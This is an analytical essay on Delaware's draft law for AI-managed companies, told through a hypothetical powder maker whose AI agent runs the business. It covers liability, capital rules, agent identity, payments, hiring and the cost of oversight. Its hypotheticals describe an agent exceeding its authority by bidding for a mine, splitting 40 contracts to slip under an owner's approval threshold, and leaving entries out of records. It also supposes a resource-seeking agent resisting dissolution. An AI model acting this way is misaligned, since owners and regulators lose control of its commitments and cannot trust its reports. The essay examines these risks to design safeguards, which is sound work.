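Before dealing with a counterparty, the AIC must give it the member's name and contact details and disclose that the member has a liability shield. It must also state that the state does not endorse the test, give the date the test will end, warn that it might end sooner, and explain where to complain. So before handing over the mine, its owners would learn that Larkmoor's licence might run out. By going ahead, they would accept that only Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in business disputes, could hear a case about the deal.

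A family living beside the plant would get no such warning, because it has no contract with the AIC. The draft also defines a counterparty as an organisation, not an individual, and permits tests only with counterparties. Under a literal reading, Larkmoor AIC could sell powder to a battery maker but could not hire a kiln operator. Elsewhere, the draft provides for consumer complaints, so this may be a drafting slip, but somebody should correct it before an AIC employs anyone.

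The agent must document every action it takes in a signed record, and an electronic mark counts as a signature. The member must do the same for its own actions, and the administrator can inspect the records on request. The agent would therefore have to document the mine bid, but because it writes its own records, an inspector would still need the seller's and the bank's records to find out whether anything was missing. The member has to keep the records for only two years after leaving the programme, although some claims against a dissolved AIC can arrive up to three years after it publishes notice of its dissolution.

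If the AIC loses its agent, the member must run the business itself and appoint another agent within 30 days. After 30 days without one, a court may dissolve the company. This keeps somebody responsible during the gap, but a member who has just switched off a misbehaving agent has only a month to replace it, and the easiest replacement might be the same model with new instructions.

### Suspension and dissolution

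The administrator can suspend or expel a member at once, and order its AIC dissolved, if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the member is breaking the rules or is about to. The grounds include crime, deceptive trading, activity outside the approved test, and harm to the interests of Delaware or its residents. The last of these could cover almost any concern an official might have. The member can appeal to the committee, but the administrator does not have to wait for the committee's decision before acting.

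An AIC also dissolves if its member chooses to end it or if it has no member. No private agreement can change the rule about having no member, which blocks Bayern's idea of a company that outlasts its last owner. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General can also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that has too little capital, breaks the law or goes beyond its stated purpose.

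Dissolving the AIC does not switch off the agent. The member has to sell the assets and pay the debts, and the AIC may keep trading for a reasonable time if that raises more money. If no member is left, the last member's legal representative may do this work but doesn't have to, and the court can appoint a receiver instead. The applicant swore at the start that it could terminate the agent, but the draft has no clause that expressly removes the agent as manager when the AIC dissolves. The committee could make this removal a condition of the licence.

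### How much money an AIC must have

Someone who wins a case against an AIC still has to collect the money. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* counts available funds among the things needed for law to work on AI agents, along with ways to identify who is responsible and trace what caused the harm. The draft requires an AIC to be "adequately capitalized", which means it must be able to stay in business, have enough capital for its kind of business, and pay its debts on time.

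The company's total assets must also exceed its liabilities plus a minimum capital amount set by the Secretary of State, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or in safe securities that it can sell quickly. These liabilities include contingent ones, which the company will owe only if something happens, such as losing a lawsuit.

Suppose the minimum is $1.0m and Larkmoor AIC has assets of $6.0m. It owes $4.5m to its bank and suppliers, and it has a contingent liability of $0.8m because a customer is suing over a bad batch. Its assets must exceed $6.3m (4.5 + 0.8 + 1.0), so the AIC fails the test and its member has to add slightly more than $0.3m. The agent can't pass the test by borrowing, because a loan increases liabilities as much as assets.

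Even that might not be enough, because if only $0.4m of the $6.0m is cash, the member must add $0.6m in cash to reach the cash minimum. That would also bring total assets to $6.6m, enough to pass the other test.

The numbers cover debts and existing claims much better than accidents that haven't happened. Suppose a fire on the new production line could spread toxic fumes over the town and cause $40m of damage, with a 1 in 200 chance each year. Nobody has a claim yet, so the fire might not count as a liability. Even if an accountant entered its average yearly cost of $0.2m ($40m ÷ 200), the AIC would still pass with $6.6m. If the fire then happened, the victims would recover less than 17% of their losses, even if they received everything the company owned ahead of its other creditors.

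The committee could treat "sufficient capital" as including enough for rare accidents, but the draft gives no figure for this and does not require liability insurance. Compulsory insurance for the largest plausible accident would probably work better than a much higher capital minimum, since few firms of Larkmoor's size could leave $40m in the bank. An insurer would also have its own reasons to inspect the kilns.

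### When the member has to pay

An AIC's debts are its own, as an LLC's are. The draft also blocks some of the arguments that lawyers use to hold an owner liable. If the AIC had adequate capital at the time of an act, the member is not liable for that act merely because the AIC was the member's tool or acted as the member's agent. The table shows the limits of this protection.

| Event at Larkmoor AIC | Position of its member, Larkmoor Materials LLC |
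|---|---|
| The AIC has adequate capital but later cannot pay its builders | It does not owe the debt merely because it is the member |
| Pell uses the AIC to sell powder with false test results | It is liable for fraud, however much capital the AIC has |
| The agent buys a mine, the stated purpose covers only making powder, and Pell knew and let it happen | It is liable for allowing business outside the purpose |
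| The AIC's capital falls below the required level | It must add money, and the AIC's creditors can enforce this |
| The AIC pays the member a dividend that the member knows will leave too little capital | It must repay the improper part |

The draft seems to contain two conflicting rules on who pays for the fire. The member must keep the AIC adequately capitalised, so $40m of new liabilities would appear to oblige it to put in about $40m. But the member does not owe the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" solely because it is the member. If the duty to add capital takes priority, the member keeps little of its limited liability; otherwise, the victims bear most of the loss. The legislature should settle this before anyone builds a plant under the law.

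Fraud and many other wrongs depend on what someone knew or intended, which is hard to prove about software. Under the draft, a court would presume that an agent and its AIC know any fact the agent holds or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent intended its own acts, the acts it directed others to take, and the consequences an ordinarily prudent person would foresee. If Larkmoor's agent had test results showing that a batch would wear out early, a customer would not have to prove that the agent understood them.

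The presumption about knowledge may go too far. A model trained on much of the world's chemistry literature can derive many facts that no plant manager would think of. An AIC could probably rebut the presumption with evidence, but the draft does not explain how.

These presumptions apply to the agent and the AIC, not to the member. Pell still can't rely on ignoring the records to protect herself, because a "willful violation of law" includes conduct that the violator should have known was of a prohibited kind. The Court of Chancery would have to decide whether this standard requires her to read several hundred messages a day.

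The mine contract might not bind the AIC. The draft makes the agent the AIC's representative, but it also limits the AIC to its stated purpose and treats outsiders as knowing whatever is in the public filings. The mine's owners should therefore read the certificate before accepting, because a court might decide they knew that a powder maker had no power to buy a mine. The draft does not require proof from the compliance system that the agent acted within its authority, although *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, in the legal newsletter The Innovation Attorney, describes such proof as a condition for a binding contract.

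### An ordinary company in between

An AIC may not be the member of another AIC. This rule is presumably meant to stop AI-managed companies from owning one another, but it restricts only the direct owner. The member can be an ordinary Delaware LLC, which can leave all its decisions to an AI agent, much as Larkmoor Materials does now. The same agent could then manage the AIC and decide, on the member's behalf, whether to add capital, replace the agent or dissolve the company.

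Under the draft, the applicant must name a human as its contact, and the representative who acts for the member must also be human. But neither has to own the member or be able to overrule its manager. The list of required information doesn't expressly include the member's owners, so if the member and another company owned each other, the form might not show it.

Control can also change hands without the change appearing on the register. Selling the AIC requires amending its public certificate. If Pell sold Larkmoor Materials instead, the certificate would still be accurate, and nobody reading it would know that she had left.

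Placing a company between Pell and the AIC also weakens the duty to add capital. Once the plant has moved into the AIC, Larkmoor Materials may own little else, and Pell is not liable for Larkmoor's debts. The applicant must prove it has adequate capital when it applies, but no clause requires it to keep that capital afterwards.

The committee could close most of these gaps without changing the draft, because it can request more information and attach conditions to a licence. It could ask for an ownership chart that ends with a named person, evidence that this person can overrule the managers of both companies, and notice before the ownership or that power changes.

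### Closed files and final decisions

The public would see little of how the programme worked. Records that firms submit would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, though officials could share them with other agencies, federal and foreign regulators, grand juries and the state auditor. Some secrecy is reasonable, since the files might describe an agent's design or name a firm's customers, but the exemption would also cover a firm's notice that something had gone wrong, which people living near the firm might need more than anyone.

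The committee must publish a final report within six months of the end of the last test, and it may also publish interim reports. The programme could start up to six months after the act becomes law, and it would then run for 30 months. The act expires after 36 months. With the latest possible start, the programme and the act would end together, and the final report might arrive six months later. Legislators would then have to decide whether to renew the act before they had seen the report.

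The draft also rules out appeals against the committee's decisions. This is useful when the committee expels a firm, because the firm can't keep trading during a long appeal. The ban is harder to justify when the committee admits a firm, because a competitor or neighbour who thought the committee had ignored a danger would have no ordinary way to challenge the licence. Allowing appeals against admissions, while letting suspensions take effect at once, would keep most of the ban's benefit.

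### The dispute over the draft

Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay, the chief executive of the AI company Norm Ai, made the case for the AIC in July in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). They argue that prohibition is unlikely to work. Nay had already argued in 2023 that several states have no clear legal bar to an AI agent running a company without a human in charge. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez expect that if the United States offers no accountable legal form for such companies, the activity will move offshore and onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. They argue that a recognised form would give injured people someone to sue, and that the trial would give legislators evidence before they wrote permanent rules. They add that other forms, including the public benefit corporation, also met opposition before they became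 common.

A company with a named member, a capital requirement and records open to inspection would be easier to oversee than Larkmoor is now. But joining the programme is voluntary, and an agent that already runs an ordinary LLC can keep doing so without meeting any of these requirements. The programme would probably attract firms that want an exemption or official recognition, and firms with little to hide. Their results would be weak evidence about the firms that did not join.

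Another objection concerns the plan's backers. Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership developing the AIC, and Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee and oversee the programme. The state also stands to gain revenue. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), corporate taxes and fees bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has pointed to the fees that AICs could add.

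None of this proves that the rules are bad, and officials do need technical advice. But the draft itself has no conflict-of-interest rule for the committee. General ethics law may cover some cases, but specifically barring anyone who invests in an applicant, or supplies its agent, from voting would easily improve the draft.

Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considered the shield itself too generous and not sufficiently justified, TechSpot reports. His criticism seems strongest for the protection against claims under agency law, which can make people responsible for those who act on their behalf. Supporters need to explain why an owner should have less of that responsibility when software acts for them.

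The dispute reached Congress on 26 October, when Representative James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer. Comer requested documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Meyer's office told reporters it was reviewing the letter, and no fuller reply appears to be public. Comer may not be able to pursue the matter for long. *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* (Sprunt, 2026) identifies the Democrat Robert Garcia as the committee's incoming chair, and Garcia may have other priorities.

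### Tying each AI to an owner and an identity

Larkmoor's agent may be more than one system. To negotiate for the mine, it could start a dozen copies of itself, use another company's model to read the geological reports, and shut them all down by evening. If one of them lied to the seller, it might be hard to tell which one, or who was responsible for it.

*How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, divides the problem of identifying AIs into two. "Thin" identity connects an AI's action to a human who may have to answer for it. "Thick" identity distinguishes the AI itself, as a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that the law can reward or penalize the right one.

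In one example, someone lets an AI app improve a slow home internet connection in 2030. The app starts seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the models no longer exist, and no one claims the model that authorised the change.

They proposed the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, in 2026. Like an AIC, it can own property, make contracts and appear in court while AI systems run it. But its owners must be identifiable humans, and everything it does must carry a secure digital certificate unique to the company. An action without the certificate doesn't legally count as the company's. The owner gives the certificate to a managing AI, which can grant narrower permissions to others, such as permission to buy salt but not to sell a kiln.

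For thin identity, this is stronger than Delaware's draft, under which public records can lead no further than an LLC. It would also make the mine's owners safer by letting them check whether an offer really came from Larkmoor. But a certificate would not show that Pell knew about the offer, so although it helps an outsider find the owner, it does not show that the owner is in control.

Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge from the AI systems' incentives. AI agents need resources to achieve their goals, and the A-corp would hold those resources. An AI in charge of an A-corp would therefore want to share control only with others that had the same goals. Over time, each A-corp should behave like a single actor and avoid harmful acts that would cost it money.

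This part of the theory is a prediction, and the AI-run shops offer little support for it so far. Claudius kept giving discounts to nearly all its customers while losing money, so a fine might not have changed its behaviour. An agent that did respond to fines would have to care about keeping its company's resources, and the same motive would make a resource-gathering agent dangerous. It might resist Pell's attempt to dissolve the company in order to keep those resources. An overseer can use the certificate and the human-owner rule without accepting this part of the theory.

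Arbel and colleagues also think voluntary adoption will not be enough, and they consider legal mandates. Delaware's draft has no mandate. The closest it comes to thick identity is requiring the AIC's operating agreement to summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training. The member can change all three without amending the agreement, as long as the summary stays accurate. The agreement is not on the public register, so a supplier that dealt with Larkmoor's agent in March could not tell from the register whether it was dealing with the same agent in June.

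## Checking payments, contracts and hiring

Larkmoor's agent doesn't need a licence to spend money. Pell gave it access to the bank account and an email address, which is enough for it to order equipment and hire staff immediately. Suppose it decides that the second production line needs a kiln operator for the night shift and $24,000 worth of saggars, the ceramic trays that hold powder inside a kiln. Both decisions are routine, and people outside Larkmoor will handle them.

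| Step | Who can see it | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The agent emails an order for saggars | The supplier, and Pell if she reads the log | The supplier, or Pell if the order needs her approval |
| The supplier accepts | The supplier | Nobody, without breaking a contract |
| Larkmoor pays the invoice | The bank | The bank, or Pell if the account needs a second approval |
| The agent advertises the job and interviews people | The job site and the applicants | The applicants, or Pell if hiring needs her approval |
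| The operator starts work | The other staff, and whoever checks the operator's identity documents | The operator, who can leave |
| Larkmoor pays wages and payroll tax | The payroll company, the bank and the tax authority | The payroll company or the bank |

If the bank blocks the payment, the cash stays in the account, but Larkmoor still owes the supplier $24,000 because the supplier has already accepted the order. Anyone who wants to prevent a purchase, rather than delay paying for it, has to act before the supplier accepts.

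### Contracts that no person has read

US law has let software make contracts for about 25 years. The main statute is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), a model law that 49 states have adopted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. The exception is New York, which relies on its own statute alongside a federal one, as Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes.

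Section 14 covers what UETA calls electronic agents, meaning programs that start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing it. Under Minnesota's version, *Automated Transactions* in the Minnesota Statutes, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, and a program can also form one with a human. If the supplier's software accepts the order at three in the morning, Larkmoor is bound to buy the saggars even if Pell was asleep. The drafters mostly had simple ordering systems in mind, but in their commentary they anticipated programs that learn from experience and expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

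Section 14 leaves the terms of the deal to ordinary contract law and doesn't settle how far a company's software can commit the company. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* suggests asking when an owner's earlier delegation and the software's later actions together amount to the owner's consent. Courts could adapt their existing rules for human representatives. Under those rules, actual authority is what Pell allowed, and apparent authority is what an outsider could reasonably believe she allowed, based on her own conduct.

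Private instructions therefore protect Pell less than she might expect. Suppose she has told the agent never to spend more than $25,000 on one contract, and it orders $60,000 of saggars from a supplier whose last dozen invoices Larkmoor paid without complaint. The supplier could reasonably assume the order was genuine. The mine's owners would have a weaker case, since few people would expect a small powder maker to let software buy a mine by email. Pell could send her regular suppliers a letter saying that any contract above $25,000 needs her signature, and give them a phone number. The letter would cost almost nothing, and a supplier who had read it could hardly claim to have been misled.

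UETA also has a rule about mistakes, which mainly protects people who deal with someone else's software. A customer who types 100 instead of 10 on Larkmoor's order page can undo the order if the page gave no chance to correct the mistake and the customer reports it promptly. The rule doesn't help Larkmoor if its own agent orders ten times as many saggars as it needs.

### What the Air Canada case decided

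The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerned a false statement, not a contract made by software. In November 2022, just after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, and linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for the lower fare within days, but the airline refused the refund.

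Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He said the chatbot was part of the website, and customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

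This small-claims decision from British Columbia doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada also argued its case poorly, trying to rely on contract terms it didn't produce, so a company with better paperwork might do better. But any company would find Rivers's main point hard to answer. If Larkmoor's agent tells a battery maker that a batch passed a moisture test when it didn't, Larkmoor will struggle to blame the agent. The case is weaker authority for the broader claim that a company must honour every promise its software makes.

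### Newer cases and model rules

In August 2026 a US federal appeals court made it harder for suppliers that don't want to deal with AI agents to keep them out using the federal anti-hacking law. Amazon had obtained an order to stop the AI company Perplexity from letting people use its browser's assistant in Amazon's store. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the court lifted the order because the law requires "access" to a computer, and Perplexity did not itself access Amazon's computers when its assistant shopped for a user.

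The ruling does not require anyone to sell to an agent. Ballard Spahr (2026), a law firm that advised retailers on the case, says retailers can still enforce their terms of service through contract and tort claims. It expects anti-hacking claims to be hardest to sustain when the agent works through the customer's own account and device. Larkmoor's saggar supplier can therefore ban automated orders in its terms, but checking large orders by phone would be better than relying on a lawsuit afterwards.

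UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) goes further than UETA in dealing with actions the user of a system didn't expect. UNCITRAL is the United Nations body for trade law, and its model law has no force until a country enacts it. The model law covers systems with unpredictable output as well as those that follow fixed rules. Unless the parties agree otherwise, it attributes a system's actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out. But the other side can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

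Under that rule, a supplier could not hold Larkmoor to an order at fifty times the market price. But it could enforce an order at a normal price for saggars that nobody needed, because the order would look normal from outside. Companies could also write terms into their own contracts to deal with surprises. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for this in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (2026), though the European Law Institute had not approved their May version.

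### What the bank knows about its customer

Before a US bank opens an account for a company, it must collect the company's name, address and tax number and verify its identity. Since 2018 the bank has also had to identify anyone who owns at least a quarter of the company and one person with significant responsibility for running it. So although Larkmoor no longer has to tell FinCEN about Pell, her name should be in the bank's files. These checks already tie payments to identifiable people, so Arbel and colleagues use them as a model for tying each AI's actions to a human.

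However, the checks mostly happen when the account opens. They confirm that Pell exists and owns Larkmoor, but they can't show whether she will still be making decisions a year later. If the agent logs in with her password, the bank's records will show that Pell paid for the saggars. Banks do monitor later payments for fraud and money laundering, but a growing manufacturer that pays its builders on time looks like a good customer.

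If the bank gave the agent its own login, its records would show which payments a person had made and how much the agent had spent on its own, and the bank could block the agent without locking Pell out. A bank that discovers software using a human's password should call the owner, even if every payment so far has been sensible.

### Recording what a person authorised

A separate login shows that the agent made a payment, but not whether Pell had allowed it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, records her permission in "mandates", which are digitally signed so that any later tampering can be detected. A checkout mandate covers what to buy and goes to the seller. A payment mandate covers how to pay and goes to the companies that process the payment.

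Both kinds of mandate start "open", with limits a person sets in advance, and become "closed" once they refer to a particular purchase. Pell might sign an open mandate letting the agent spend up to $30,000 on saggars with the company card. When the agent finds a set for $24,000, the closed payment mandate links that amount to that order. If she later disputes the charge, the card company can compare the purchase with the limits she signed.

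Mastercard has developed a related system with Google called Verifiable Intent. It links the person's authorisation to a cryptographic key that usually depends on their own device, so a seller or card issuer can check what the person approved without trusting the agent's logs. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure sign-in, describes the system as the evidence layer. Google and Mastercard have both contributed their designs to FIDO. Visa's own scheme, the Trusted Agent Protocol, helps merchants tell approved shopping agents from other bots.

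These systems should settle many arguments about who approved what, but they can't show that the approval was wise. If Pell signed a mandate for "anything the plant needs, up to $1m", the agent could stay within it and leave a complete audit trail while she lost track of the business. AP2 also lets the agent itself authorise the closed version. The agent needs this to buy things while she is asleep, but her limits are then the only part of the record that reflects her own judgement.

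AP2 also doesn't yet cover all the payments a firm like Larkmoor would make. It began with card payments, and support for bank transfers is still only planned. A plant buys everyday supplies by card, but it usually pays builders and equipment makers by transfer against an invoice. Verifiable Intent also shows each party only the details it needs, which is good for privacy but means that a saggar supplier would see only its own order.

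### Payments that don't pass through a bank

Larkmoor's agent could also pay in stablecoins, digital tokens that an issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar each. AP2 includes a sample in which an agent pays through x402 with no human present. x402 is a protocol for payments between programs, commonly in stablecoins. Whoever holds the secret key to a wallet can send its tokens within seconds, without a bank checking the payment first. The transfer usually appears on a public blockchain, but under a string of characters rather than a name.

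A buyer can ask a card company to reverse a payment, but there is often nobody to ask when the payment is in stablecoins. Under the AI Agent Store's *Terms of Service*, for example, payments on its task market settle directly on a blockchain, and the operator does not mediate disputes or accept liability for non-payment.

Stablecoin payments still face some checks. The GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in 2025, puts US stablecoin issuers under anti-money-laundering rules and requires them to be able to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order. Exchanges that turn tokens into dollars also have to identify their customers. But these companies act after a payment has been made or when tokens are exchanged for dollars, and an issuer has no reason to freeze tokens when a powder maker buys too many saggars.

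The most important question for Pell is who holds the key to Larkmoor's wallet. If only the agent has it, she owns the money through Larkmoor but can't move it or stop the agent from spending it. She can use a wallet that needs two keys for every payment and keep one herself. A bank reviewing Larkmoor should ask whether the firm has any wallets and, if so, ask Pell to send a small payment from each without the agent's help.

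### Who employs the kiln operator

The agent may choose the new operator and set the shifts, but it can't be the employer because it is not a legal person. Larkmoor is the employer, much as Andon Labs is for the staff whom an AI manages at Andon Market. US law attaches several duties to that role, and some of them need a human:

- Within three business days of the operator's first day, someone acting for Larkmoor must examine documents that prove identity and the right to work, and sign a form under penalty of perjury.
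- Larkmoor must withhold tax from wages and file returns signed by a person with authority to do so.
- Larkmoor must keep the workplace free of serious recognised hazards. Manufacturers with more than ten employees must also keep a record of injuries, and a company executive must certify the yearly summary. With eleven employees, Larkmoor is just over the line.

The tax duty is Pell's strongest reason to keep watch. Suppose the agent withholds $40,000 from wages and, short of cash, spends it on the second line instead of sending it to the tax authority. A person who is responsible for paying that tax and wilfully fails to do so can owe the full amount personally, even if the company is an LLC. Ignoring an obvious risk can count as wilful, so Pell could owe the $40,000 herself because she didn't check.

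People can sign any of these forms without reading them, and a payroll company will prepare most of the tax paperwork. But each form names a person an inspector can question. For example, the inspector could ask for the latest injury summary, then call the executive who certified it and ask what happened in the worst accident listed.

Many of these duties don't apply to independent contractors. Task platforms usually classify workers as contractors in their terms. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement*, for example, rules out employment by either the platform or the person who posts the task. But US courts and agencies look at how people actually work, especially who controls how they do it, so the label alone doesn't determine a worker's status. A kiln operator who works Larkmoor's shifts on Larkmoor's equipment would almost certainly be an employee, whatever the agent wrote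 in the contract.

Shorter jobs are harder to classify, and courts abroad have disagreed even about taxi apps. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) contrasts the UK Supreme Court's 2021 ruling that Uber drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage with a January 2026 ruling in Amsterdam that reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers. It argues that AI agents strengthen the case for employment because they specify tasks exactly. This is more convincing for someone who takes instructions from an agent all day than for someone who photographs a shopfront once, because a customer can specify the photograph exactly without controlling how the photographer works.

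### Platforms where AI agents hire people

Many of the errands an AI-run firm needs done are too small for a job advert. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets people and AI agents post tasks such as inspecting a storefront or collecting a package. The agent can choose the worker, and the site holds the payment until someone approves proof of the work. The site advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but a profile is easy to create and does not show that its owner has found work.

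Two studies counted the tasks instead. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected 303 listings on 20 February. About a third of them (99) came through software connections. The share posted by AI agents could be higher or lower, because people can also use such connections and agents can use the ordinary website. The median pay was $25 per worker. The listings offered 12,049 places, and workers had apparently filled only about 295 of them, although the site had received more than 50,000 applications.

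By the end of May, the site still showed little sign of large-scale hiring. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman, and found that requesters had already cancelled 531. Removing adverts and other posts that weren't tasks left 779 listings. Only 72 of these had a label naming an agent or bot as the requester, and they came from 20 display names. Two rival sites were almost empty.

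A WIRED reporter who offered to work through the site for $5 an hour heard from no bots, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents*. He then applied for tasks, but had earned nothing after two days. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for a startup, and when he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours.

Agents can hire people for errands, but there is little evidence so far that they do it often. The studies raise more concern about how little workers can find out about who is hiring them. In February, 300 of the 303 listings were labelled "human", including every one posted through a software connection. HRD's *AI's latest side hustle* raises the possibility that the hirer is an agent built by an anonymous developer, running on servers in another country and paying in cryptocurrency. YeckehZaare found that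 workers were asked to prove who they were in almost 31% of the tasks, so a worker may have to send identification to a hirer who provides none.

Payment may be the better place to check. The JURIST article reports that RentAHuman's payment page used ordinary cards and bank transfers, so a bank or card company should know who funded the account. The site also refused to offer tasks to the article's author because they were in Iran, so it can screen people when it has a legal reason to. In February, however, 13 of the 303 listings quoted their price in cryptocurrency. A platform could close most of this gap by identifying whoever funds each agent and showing workers that name.

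### Whether workers and suppliers would object

Larkmoor's eleven employees might notice trouble before the bank does. They can see the new line being built, and they know whether anyone has relined the old kiln. They can refuse an unsafe order, leave, or report the plant to the workplace-safety regulator, and federal law protects employees from punishment for reporting it. That law generally doesn't protect independent contractors.

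Suppliers are a less reliable check, because they earn more when Larkmoor buys more. How much they ask about the company depends on how they are paid. A supplier that delivers $24,000 of saggars on 60 days' credit may ask about Larkmoor's plans, because it has to consider whether Larkmoor will still be able to pay in two months. If the agent pays in advance, the supplier has little reason to ask.

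Both checks weaken when the agent divides the work. Suppose Larkmoor is buying land for a plant that its neighbours would oppose. A surveyor who handled the whole purchase might ask what it was for. But if one person photographs a field, another collects a map from the county office and a third delivers a letter to the farmer, each has done an ordinary errand and has nothing to report. Adding workers doesn't help if each sees only a harmless piece. JURIST applies the same reasoning to crime and warns that an agent can hand out such errands far faster than a human organiser could.

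Honest workers alone also can't work out which tasks belong to the same project. YeckehZaare tried to group related listings but could match them only by the requesters' display names, which don't prove that the requester is the same. The platform and the payment company know more because they can see which account funded each task. They could look for many small tasks that involve the same person or place and ask the account holder to explain them. At Larkmoor, Pell could require one named employee to approve every errand for a given project, so that at least one person knew what the project was for.

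### Forty contracts below the threshold

Dividing purchases can defeat an owner's approval rule in the same way. Suppose the agent must get Pell's approval for any contract of $25,000 or more. To equip the second line, it signs 40 contracts of $24,000 each over six weeks, for saggars, pipes, sensors, wiring and so on. Every contract is below the threshold, so none needs Pell's approval, but together they commit Larkmoor to $960,000.

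The agent may have chosen small orders because it had learned that they go through in minutes while large ones wait until Monday, without intending to deceive her. Banks see the same pattern when customers split cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 level at which the bank must report them. Splitting deposits for this reason is a crime in the US, even if the customers earned the cash honestly. No such law prohibits getting around Pell's rule, and the 40 suppliers, who know nothing about the rule, can probably all enforce their contracts.

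A cumulative limit would catch this early. If the agent could commit no more than $100,000 in any 60 days without approval, it could sign the first four contracts, which total $96,000. The fifth would bring the total to $120,000, so it would go to Pell, who could ask what the other four were for. The first $96,000 might still have been badly spent, but Larkmoor would have avoided committing the remaining $864,000.

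The limit has to count what Larkmoor has promised to pay, not just what it has already paid. Suppose each supplier asks for a 10% deposit. The 40 deposits of $2,400 come to $96,000, so a $100,000 limit on payments would let all 40 contracts through, and Larkmoor would owe another $864,000 later. A bank sees only payments, so it can't enforce a limit on promises by itself. Larkmoor needs a register of contracts, and someone should compare it with what suppliers believe they have agreed, because the agent could leave entries out.

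The total must also cover every account, card, wallet and company that the agent can use. Otherwise the agent could stay below the limit on each while exceeding it overall. Rules that apply to one decision at a time have the same gap. If an owner set a $30 refund limit for Skyfall's Steve-001, the agent could still issue a thousand refunds of $29 unless another rule capped the total.

### Approving, capping and auditing

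Pell could avoid the threshold problem by approving every commitment, but that takes time. Suppose Larkmoor makes 600 commitments a month, from single bags of salt to building contracts, and an hour of Pell's or an auditor's time is worth $50. The table compares rough costs on those assumptions.

| Method | Monthly cost | What it does best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pell approves every commitment | 600 × 5 minutes = 50 hours, or $2,500 | Stops a single bad contract before it binds Larkmoor | Patterns across many contracts, and anything she approves without reading |
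| A cumulative cap, with Pell reviewing 20 exceptions | 20 × 15 minutes = 5 hours, or $250 | Stops small commitments from adding up | A harmful contract that fits under the cap, and anything missing from the register |
| An auditor checks 60 commitments afterwards | 60 × 20 minutes = 20 hours, or $1,000 | Finds false records, if the auditor asks suppliers and the bank | Most single bad contracts, and every loss that has already happened |

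The $2,500 doesn't include losses from waiting for approval. If the agent has to wait until morning to replace a failed pump, the kiln may lose a night's production. Pell would also make 600 decisions a month, and after a few weeks of sensible requests she would probably start approving them without much thought. Requiring approval for every action makes more sense in a new agent's first month than at a firm that has been running for a year.

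A random audit of 60 out of 600 commitments has only a one in ten chance of including a particular bad contract. If all 40 of the $24,000 contracts fell in the same month, the sample would probably include about four of them, but each might look normal on its own. Sorting the whole list by amount first would work better, because 40 contracts just below $25,000 would then stand out.

For Larkmoor, a mixture would be cheaper and probably safer than approving everything. Pell could personally approve the few commitments that are hard to undo, such as leases, loans and any stake in a mine. If there were 15 a month and each took 20 minutes, they would take her 5 hours. Adding the cap and the audit brings the total to 30 hours, or $1,500. The bank should hold the spending limits and change them only after speaking to Pell, so that an agent can't raise its own cap.

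## Checking land, permits, mines and factories

A bank can limit what Larkmoor's agent spends, but opening a mine also requires approval from landowners, government offices, lenders and sometimes courts. Most of them can send someone to look at the site. Suppose the mine's owners reject the agent's bid, and the agent proposes to develop a new lithium deposit instead. Pell would probably have years to notice and object, unless the agent could shorten the process or avoid needing some of these approvals.

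### Who has to agree to a mine

A mine usually goes through the stages in the table, though they overlap and the details vary by country.

| Stage | Who must agree | What AI could speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | The landowner or the office that issues exploration permits | Choosing where to drill, using old maps, surveys and rock samples |
| Mineral rights | Whoever owns the minerals, often a government | Searching title records and drafting offers |
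| Studies | Geologists and engineers who sign the estimates of ore and cost | Modelling the deposit and comparing mine designs |
| Environmental review | National and local agencies, often after hearings and lawsuits | Drafting reports and answering public comments |
| Finance | Lenders, investors and insurers | Building financial models and preparing documents |
| Construction | Contractors, building inspectors and the power company | Scheduling work and revising designs |
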